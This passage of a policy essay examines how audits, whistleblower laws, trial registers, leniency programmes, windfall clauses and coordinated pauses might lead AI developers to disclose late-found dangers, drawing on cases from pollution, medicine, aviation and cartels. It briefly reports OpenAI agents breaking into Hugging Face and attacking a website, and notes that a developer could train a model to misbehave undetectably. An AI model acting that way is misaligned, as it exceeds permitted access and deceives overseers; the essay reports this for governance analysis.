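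An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that letting firms hire their own auditors is a serious weakness. Large polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had independent teams repeat some of the measurements. The factories' auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

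Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new auditing system. The researchers chose these plants' auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

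The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. It also concerned pollution, which another team can remeasure the next day. But two competent auditors might disagree about whether an AI model is likely to deceive its developer, and an auditor who wants to keep a client can resolve the doubt in the client's favour.

Illinois adopted none of the changes that Duflo and colleagues made. Its auditors may also depend more on each client than Gujarat's did, because very few companies are large enough to need an audit. An auditor with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves. A state could assign the auditors itself and charge developers a fee to pay for them. Illinois already charges developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law.

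The audit is also narrow. It covers the law's rules on safety frameworks, risk summaries and misleading statements, but not the duty to report incidents. The auditor must check whether the developer followed its own safety plan, but need not test its models. Officials receive a redacted copy of the report, and the law gives them no right to see the redacted passages. An auditor might still come across a hidden finding, because the developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably needed for the audit.

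Audits are also hard to get through a legislature. An early version of New York's bill required them, but the final law does not. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, which led to a compromise close to the Californian law.

More frequent inspections do not always raise compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports an experiment in which Duflo and colleagues doubled how often Gujarat's regulator inspected certain plants, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors were already good at identifying the worst polluters, and the random visits found fewer of them. Random inspection is a good way to learn how common concealment is, but a regulator that wants to catch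 the worst offenders also needs to follow tips and suspicions.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company could see a bad result on the day it arrives, while there is still time to stop the release, whereas an annual audit may come months after a launch. In September 2026, Amodei proposed using such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

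On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta describe it as promising four layers of controls and audits. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that these include an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that breaks it may lose only goodwill, though one that falsely tells customers it has passed an audit could face action from the FTC.

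It is too early to judge these promises by their results, but banking shows that inspectors can have evidence of wrongdoing and still not expose it. American regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the bank's main regulator did not stop them for years. In a 2017 review of its own work, the regulator found that its examiners had known by early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices but had not properly followed them up.

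If an AI company decides which files an evaluator may see, it can withhold a bad result, just as OpenAI's narrow brief to METR and Redwood Research left out the May incidents. If the evaluator must keep everything confidential, the company can learn from the criticism, but the public has no protection when managers ignore it. A useful agreement would therefore let the evaluator choose what to examine and report a danger to a regulator without asking the company first.

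### Employees who could talk

Insiders are often better placed than inspectors to find wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, more than either auditors or the main stock-market regulator did. Of the whistleblowers whom the researchers could identify, 82 per cent said they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

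California's SB 53 is meant to prevent such treatment. A developer may not punish certain employees, or silence them by contract, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee sues and shows that speaking out contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

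SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who discovers the monitoring fault would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. SB 53 also limits protection to disclosures made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. An employee who goes to a journalist, or warns the owner of a website attacked by the company's agents, has weaker legal protection.

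Illinois will introduce similar protection in 2027, without California's rule on the burden of proof. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's general employment law protects people who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger need not be catastrophic, so an employee worried about bad medical advice may be better protected in New York than in California. The EU's general whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect AI staff nationwide.

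In the earlier example with 22 insiders, the chance that at least one talks is 36 per cent. Legal protection that doubled each person's chance of talking would raise that to 59 per cent, or to 43 per cent if it covered only six of the 22.

A reward may persuade employees to report wrongdoing when legal protection does not. An employee who exposes a company for defrauding the American government can receive a share of what the government recovers. Such cases are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. None of the three state laws on AI offers such a reward.

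### Making companies publish bad results

Medicine has gone further than most industries in making companies publish unwelcome evidence. Since 2000, researchers have been able to list a trial in a public American register before it starts and state the main outcome they plan to measure. Journals, and later the law, made this compulsory for many trials. If a company withholds an unfavourable trial or reports a different outcome, others can now find out by comparing the register with what the company published.

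Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Researchers found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 from 2000 onwards. In about half of the later trials, they found a benefit on some other outcome, so they could have claimed success if they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results.

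Critics object that much else changed around 2000. Patients in the comparison groups were getting better care, which reduced the benefit a new treatment could add, and earlier researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest benefits. The trials were also publicly funded, so we can learn little from the results about companies that hide evidence to protect sales.

Antidepressants provide a more direct test, because drug companies must give their trial results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) even if they never publish them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compares the FDA's records with the journal articles. Journals accurately reported 11 per cent of the unfavourable trials for older drugs and 47 per cent for drugs approved later. Registration may not be the only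 cause of this improvement, and more than half of the unfavourable results for the later drugs were still missing or misleadingly described.

Weak enforcement is one reason rules like these fall short. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results within a year of the trial finishing. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41 per cent had met the deadline, and 36 per cent had no results posted. The FDA could have fined offenders more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

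A public register of planned safety tests could do something similar for AI. If a developer registered a test and then stopped it after a worrying early result, outsiders would know to ask why. The state laws do not require such a register, and it would not reveal tests that a developer never planned.

### When medical device makers lost their secret file

For 20 years, the FDA let makers of certain medical devices, such as breast implants and heart valves, report injuries and faults in quarterly summaries that the public could not see. Most doctors and a former deputy head of the agency did not know the reports existed. A journalist revealed the programme in March 2019. Three months later, the FDA ended it and released 6 million reports. The public database held 9 million reports for the same period, so about two in five reports had been secret.

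Cunningham and Kao (2025), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, compared types of device that had secret reports with types that did not, before and after the reports were released. Applications to sell new devices fell by 19 per cent in the affected markets relative to the others. Fewer companies did research in the affected markets, mainly because established ones left. The companies that entered brought devices that were more novel, safer and of higher quality.

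The decline is less clearly good news for scrupulous developers than it appears, because companies seem to have learned from their rivals' problems that some kinds of device were riskier than they had thought. If companies had given up because they could no longer hide their own faults, applications should have started to fall when the FDA began winding the programme down. Applications fell only after the full release, and mainly in response to reports about competitors' devices. They also fell in related markets that had no secret reports.

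Companies that already had devices in the affected markets were more likely to know about the secret reports, and they moved research to markets that had attracted less scrutiny. Some may have been avoiding dangerous products, and others attention. The study does not show whether patients benefited overall, because some of the abandoned devices might have helped people.

The case also shows a weakness of reporting only to officials. The manufacturers had permission to report this way, and the FDA had the evidence, but doctors choosing an implant did not have it. Confidential incident reports under the AI laws could have the same effect if officials collect them and do little else.

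### Can harsh rules lead to more hiding?

Strict rules can encourage companies to hide a danger if they penalise the danger itself. In the basic example used earlier, a developer with no conscience hides a danger if the chance of exposure is below 35 per cent. An extra fine of 20 for concealment lowers that threshold to 29 per cent. If the fine is for the danger instead, the threshold rises to 46 per cent, because an honest developer always pays the fine and a concealer pays only if exposed.

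The American state laws mostly avoid this mistake, because they punish the failure to report an incident and not the incident itself. But an honest report may help victims who sue, or reveal that the developer broke its own safety framework, which carries the same maximum fine as failing to report. A strict duty can also encourage a developer not to investigate. New York and Illinois limit this a little by starting the 72 hours when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer therefore cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion, though it can still avoid learning the facts.

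Uber hid a data theft despite having a duty to disclose it. In 2016, hackers stole personal data on 57 million of its customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000, had them sign confidentiality agreements and told neither the victims nor the FTC, which was already investigating an earlier breach. It disclosed the theft a year later, after a new chief executive took over, and paid $148 million to settle with the states.

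A jury also convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime, and he was sentenced to three years' probation. State laws requiring companies to notify victims had not been enough to make Uber disclose the theft, but Sullivan's conviction gave executives at other companies a personal reason not to do the same. Penalties for individuals are most useful when a company expects to gain more from secrecy than any fine could take away. They also make it more important to punish only people who knowingly hide something, because an engineer who fears prison for an honest mistake may stop recording what goes wrong.

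## Which institutions make it cheaper to come forward?

In the basic example, a developer that reports a danger loses 35, including 30 in expected winnings because repairs take time. It may also face fines and lawsuits. Most institutions that encourage disclosure reduce the fines and lawsuits, but only a few address the lost time.

### A discount for confessing

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much leniency a confession should earn. Suppose the fine for a violation is 100 and the authorities catch one violator in four. Silence then costs a violator 25 on average. If the law charges 25 to anyone who confesses, violators lose nothing by confessing, and breaking the law is no more attractive than before. The authorities save money because they only have to investigate people who have not confessed. In general, the fine for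 confessing should be

$$r = ps$$

where $s$ is the full fine and $p$ is the chance of being caught. The discount is largest when the authorities are least likely to catch the violator. Someone who confesses before the police have any evidence should pay little, and someone who waits until they have a strong case should pay nearly the full fine.

Forgiving the whole fine would weaken deterrence, because a careless company could create a danger, report it and pay nothing. This is less of a worry in a race, where a developer that reports a danger is already penalised by losing time. But the lost time also makes reporting less attractive than in the model, where companies that report pay only the reduced fine.

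In the earlier example, where the fine for the danger itself is 20, developers gain more by hiding evidence than by reporting it if the chance of exposure is below 46 per cent. Waiving the fine for developers that report themselves would lower that threshold to 29 per cent. This helps, but a developer with no conscience would still stay silent if the chance of exposure were 25 per cent.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons why people do not confess in practice. The reduction in penalty for confessing may be too small. Some people underestimate the penalty or the chance of being caught, or do not realise they have broken a rule. Others know they are unlikely to be caught. This last reason affects who wins a race, because a safe harbour attracts developers that expect exposure but does little to change the behaviour of the most skilled concealers.

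### Pilots who report their mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting programme the following year. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, receives the reports and removes pilots' names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. The programme has collected about two million reports.

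Pilots will evidently report mistakes on these terms, but we cannot tell from the number of reports how many crashes they prevented. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites a 2004 government review which found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring the scheme's effectiveness. Flying has become much safer since 1975, but some of that improvement may come from better aircraft and training.

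AI developers would find it harder than pilots to report on the same terms. A pilot loses almost nothing by reporting a mistake, and the report seldom helps a competitor. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so removing the pilot's name is usually enough to hide who made the report. The co-pilot or air traffic control may also have noticed the mistake, which gives the pilot another reason to report it.

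Airlines can report their own violations under a separate programme, which Southwest Airlines used in March 2007. It told the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying passengers on some of them for several more days. Two FAA inspectors told Congress, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million. A safe harbour for AI developers could go wrong in the same way unless the developer has to stop using the dangerous model and someone other than the official who accepted the report checks that it has stopped.

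### Cartel members who confess first

Cartels are groups of companies that secretly agree not to compete, for example by fixing prices. In August 1993, the US Department of Justice expanded its leniency programme to guarantee immunity to the first member to confess before an investigation began. The immunity also covers employees who cooperate. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

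More confessions could just mean that there were more cartels. But if leniency works, the authorities should discover more cartels at first, because members confess, and fewer later, because companies form fewer cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested for this pattern in 20 years of American cases, and the results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. By contrast, Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme made collusion harder, though his data include little of the period after the Commission revised the programme in 2002.

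Leniency has also exposed companies that held back a technology. In 2021, the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first and take the immunity. A developer has no such fear if it alone knows about a danger, but it might if a rival were hiding the same flaw. Suppose each of two developers has a 25 per cent chance of exposure, and the offer of immunity creates a 30 per cent chance that its rival confesses first and exposes both. Each developer's total chance of exposure is then about 48 per cent, above the 35 per cent limit in the basic example.

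A company may also confess to a minor offence to protect a major one. Some authorities offer extra leniency to a company under investigation for one cartel if it reveals another. Economists have found that, in theory, linking leniency across products in this way could lead companies to form minor cartels that they are willing to give up.

### Polluters who report paperwork

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered leniency to polluters since 1995. If a company finds a violation through regular checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine. The company must still pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rule. Violations that caused serious harm, or might have, don't qualify. Toffel and Short report that almost 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

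Most of these violations seem to have been minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that companies reported with those that the EPA found itself. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the self-reported violations and 17 per cent of those the EPA found. The average fine, before any reduction for reporting, was $5,674 for self-reported violations and $17,800 for those the agency handled through its own administrative procedures.

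The way the EPA reduces fines may explain the difference. A company gains by reporting only if

$$x > 1-p$$

where $x$ is the share of the fine that the agency waives and $p$ is the chance that it would have found the violation itself. If it finds one violation in ten, it must waive more than 90 per cent of the fine. The telephone company GTE, which had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites, easily met this condition. It had gained only $52,264 by staying silent, and the agency waived $2.38 million, or 98 per cent of the fine. A factory that had saved a fortune by not installing filters would have had to pay most of its fine.

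Pfaff and Sanchirico also consider the explanation that some companies reported minor violations to distract the agency from major ones, but they had no data to test it. People harmed by illegal emissions can also sue a company after it reports them, while lawsuits over missing paperwork are less likely.

Toffel and Short (2007) found that after companies reported their own violations of any kind, regulators inspected their facilities less often and the facilities complied better with the law. Short (2008), summarising a later draft in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, adds that accidents causing toxic pollution became less common, but that this improvement was significant only at facilities with good past records. Regulators eased their scrutiny only of these facilities. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), concludes that self-reporting can help regulators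 identify companies that police themselves. Some of these companies may have been about to improve anyway, so we can't credit the policy with the whole change.

Fewer inspections would also be a useful reward for a scrupulous AI developer. But Toffel and Short note that companies are most likely to confess when they fear being caught, for example after a recent inspection or prosecution. A regulator that offers leniency without inspecting anyone should expect few serious confessions.

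A developer with a late danger is more like the factory that saved money on filters than like GTE. Staying silent lets it keep its place in the race. If it comes forward it loses that place, and waiving a fine does not restore it.

### Confidential reports from AI developers

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the business professor Timothy Laseter warned that companies might hide flaws if they feared that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, also quotes Laseter's colleague Chris Parker, who compares the problem to product recalls and argues that companies need both incentives to disclose defects and credible consequences if they do not act.

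*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers send safety information to governments, independent experts and one another. Reports would cover near misses and dangerous abilities as well as actual harm, so they would include many dangers that developers find before release. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which would be one of the companies reporting. The table shows how the proposal would reduce each disadvantage of reporting, and gives a weakness of each measure.

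| Cost to the developer | Proposed remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn trade secrets | Only governments receive details of how the model works | A safety finding may reveal those details |
| The developer's reputation suffers | Rivals and experts receive reports without the developer's name | They may recognise the developer from its tests |
| Victims or officials sue | A safe harbour protects information that the developer reports | Victims may lose compensation |
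| Rivals report nothing | Only developers that contribute reports receive them | A developer may contribute trivial reports |

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the first two weaknesses. The second is serious because so few companies train the most capable models. Kolt and colleagues would give governments the developers' names, and they suggest penalising false reports and using independent auditors to help detect them. In a voluntary scheme, each developer could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as it took part in good faith.

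Sharing reports only with contributors is the most promising part of the proposal, because developers would receive valuable information in return for disclosing their own bad news. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has had an agreement since 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Participation alone is weak evidence of openness, though, because a company can join and still withhold its worst finding.

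Confidentiality also keeps customers from learning about dangers, as happened when the FDA kept reports about medical devices secret. Security researchers who practise responsible disclosure partly solve this problem by publishing a flaw after a fixed period, often 90 days. A similar time limit would give an AI developer time to fix its product before customers and rivals heard about the danger. The protection could end sooner if the developer kept selling the product without fixing it.

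### Dangers found after release

American courts commonly expect a manufacturer to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale if a reasonable company would do so. What is reasonable depends on how serious the danger is and whether the manufacturer can reach the people at risk. Courts are more reluctant to require a recall unless a regulator has ordered one. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can reach its users easily and repair or withdraw the model for all of them at once. If it has published the model for anyone to download, it can issue a warning but cannot recall the copies.

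Regulators and courts can make it less risky for a company to withdraw or repair a product. If a company reports a defect and starts a recall within 20 working days, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission does not normally make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous, which could help people who sue the company. American courts also generally do not allow victims to use a later repair as proof that the original product was defective. A company that acts quickly can therefore avoid creating some evidence against itself, though victims can still sue over their injuries.

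In *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998), Ben-Shahar considered whether a company should pay for injuries from a danger that nobody could have known about when it sold the product. Suppose a developer discovers such a danger after it has already caused injuries costing 60. If the developer stays silent, there will be further injuries costing 40, and there is a 25 per cent chance that someone else exposes the danger. If nobody exposes it, the victims never learn what hurt them.

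| | Cost of warning customers | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for every injury | 60 | 25 |
| Developer pays only if it could have known of the danger | 0 | 10 |

A developer that must pay for every injury does better by staying silent, because a warning would tell past victims whom to sue. Issuing the warning becomes the better choice if the developer is not liable for dangers it could not have known about.

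But the excuse leaves the earlier victims to bear their own losses and may discourage developers from looking for danger. A court would have to decide whether the developer could not have known of the danger or had avoided finding out. A developer that had to pay for every injury would have more reason to test its product before release.

The European Union's revised product liability rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They generally excuse a company for a defect that nobody could have discovered, but only if that remained true for as long as the company controlled the product. A developer that can update its model may therefore be liable for dangers that scientists could not have discovered on launch day.

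A company can also offer to buy a dangerous product back, as Spier discusses in *Product Safety, Buybacks, and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2011). A generous price encourages customers to return it, but also pays those who were about to throw theirs away.

### A share for the loser

A developer has less reason to hide a danger if losing the race is not a disaster. Suppose two developers agree that the winner will give the loser a share $t$ of the prize. In the basic example, the gain from hiding a danger becomes

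$$30(1-2t)+5$$

Without prize sharing, a developer loses 35 by disclosing. If the loser gets 20 per cent of the prize, that loss falls to 23, so a developer with a 25 per cent chance of exposure would disclose. If the loser gets half, disclosing loses the developer only the direct cost of 5, but then neither developer has much reason to compete. A weak company might also enter the race just to collect the loser's share.

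Developers could instead adopt a windfall clause, promising in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner in the basic example had to donate half of the prize, the gain from hiding would fall to 20. This assumes that the developer does not care which company donates.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader $\Delta$ ahead chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$ and $e$ is the enmity between the teams. With a windfall clause, the safety level becomes

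$$s=\frac{\Delta(1-\tau w)}{(1-\tau)e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here $\tau$ is the share of the prize that the winner donates and $w$ measures how much the firms dislike the donations. If $w$ is 0, they value a donation as much as winning the money themselves, and if it is 1, they think the donation is as bad as a disaster. The table applies the formula to the earlier example in which the leader is only 0.1 ahead and enmity is at its maximum.

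| Share of the prize donated | Leader's safety if $w=0$ | Leader's safety if $w=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% |
| 80% | 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 100% | 64% |

Bova and colleagues find that firms often benefit from signing the clause, especially when the race is very dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Their version takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up part of the prize alone. Like the original race model, theirs is about corner-cutting, and no firm in it discovers a danger late.

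A windfall clause would also do little for an ordinary product launch, because it applies only to enormous profits. A winner that made such profits might still break its promise to share them. Bova and colleagues note that the winner could become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. It could also hide profits in subsidiaries or spend them before they count towards the clause's threshold.

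OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt that profit caps will last. In 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in October 2025, it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares.

OpenAI's 2018 charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If rivals believed this promise, a leading developer that found a danger late could take time to fix it without fear that OpenAI would overtake it.

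But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified for its help, and the two would have to agree on the details. A rival that had just disclosed a serious danger might no longer seem safety-conscious or close to success, so it could be refused help when it most needed it. A project could also exaggerate its progress to persuade OpenAI to stop competing.

### Paying developers to stop

In *Rewarding Failure*, Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki consider how the law could encourage companies to share failed research, such as a trial that proves a vaccine toxic. Suppose five designs look equally promising, but only one works. If the first company shows that its design fails, the next company's chance of choosing the right one rises from 20 to 25 per cent. If the prize is worth 100, this information is worth 5 to the next company but nothing to the company that paid for the research. Companies therefore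 invest too little, and some wait for others to fail first.

Guerra and colleagues compare several remedies. Trade secrecy stops rivals from using what a company learned from a failure for free, but it also leaves them to repeat the failure. A subsidy can pay companies to publish what they learned. A "negative patent" would give a company exclusive rights over its discovery that something does not work. That seems a poor way to spread safety warnings, because rivals would have to pay to avoid a danger. It would also be hard to prove that a rival had avoided a design because of someone else's research.

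In their model, a modest reward may persuade the owner of a failed project to publish, because the project has nothing to sell. A developer with a dangerous product that customers would still buy needs a much larger reward. In the basic example, if the chance of exposure is 25 per cent, a developer that hides the danger can expect 60 in winnings minus 25 in losses, or 35. If coming forward means abandoning the product and paying 5 in disclosure costs, a fund must offer the developer more than 40 (the 35 it gives up plus the 5 it pays).

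This offer would also appeal to a rival with a safe product and a 20 per cent chance of winning. That rival expects only 20 from the race, so it would gain by inventing a danger and collecting the 40. Developers that were losing would gain the most from false claims.

The fund could pay only after an independent laboratory had reproduced the danger. That would stop the crudest frauds, but a developer could train a model to misbehave, and the laboratory might not be able to detect this. The fund could instead refund part of what the developer had spent. This would make false claims less profitable for companies that had spent little, but it would also reward waste, and the refund might not persuade the leading developer to give up a valuable prize.

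### Stopping together

A developer keeps its place in the race if its rivals pause until it finishes a repair, or if they have to make the same repair. Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate if each has little to lose when others break their word. An agreement to pause could limit that loss by letting every developer resume work as soon as one does.

Scientists have organised such a pause before. In 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. Researchers appear to have complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the following February. But these researchers were mostly academics who risked losing some months of work, whereas AI companies could lose customers and investors.

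AI companies would also find it harder to trust one another. Suppose all developers agree to a three-month pause, but one that is a month behind secretly keeps working and ends the pause two months ahead. By the earlier formula, its chance of winning rises from 45 to 60 per cent if luck matters a lot, and from 12 to 98 per cent if small leads decide the race. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that firms can keep pacing themselves only if they notice cheating soon enough.

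Outsiders can easily check whether a company has released a product, but not whether its engineers are still improving it. A pause in releases alone would still help a developer that mainly feared a rival would reach customers first, but it would help less if rivals used the time to build better products. A developer that needed more time for ordinary reasons could also falsely report a danger to hold everyone else back. The agreement should therefore require evidence that rivals can test on their own models.

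Competition law is a further obstacle, because American and European rules restrict agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's defence that price competition would lead to dangerous work. A court might still allow rivals to agree on a short pause to repair a specific fault, but developers could not be sure of that.

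Courts have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969, the largest American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. AI companies could likewise use a safety pause to postpone expensive safeguards or keep out a new competitor. Companies could ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge an agreement, but an answer can take months, so they would have to ask before anyone had found a danger.

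A government can avoid the problem by ordering the pause itself. Many carmakers used airbags from Takata, which pleaded guilty in 2017 to a fraud involving false test data. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, coordinated the recall and set priorities for replacing the airbags, so the carmakers did not have to negotiate a schedule among themselves.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would give federal officials emergency powers over certain powerful AI systems. Buie-Moltz reports that developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down these systems. If one developer reported a shared flaw, officials with such powers might be able to make its American rivals stop too. The developer would be less afraid to report the flaw if it knew every affected product would be suspended for the same period. But if its closest rival were in another country,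 the developer might still have to stop while that rival continued.
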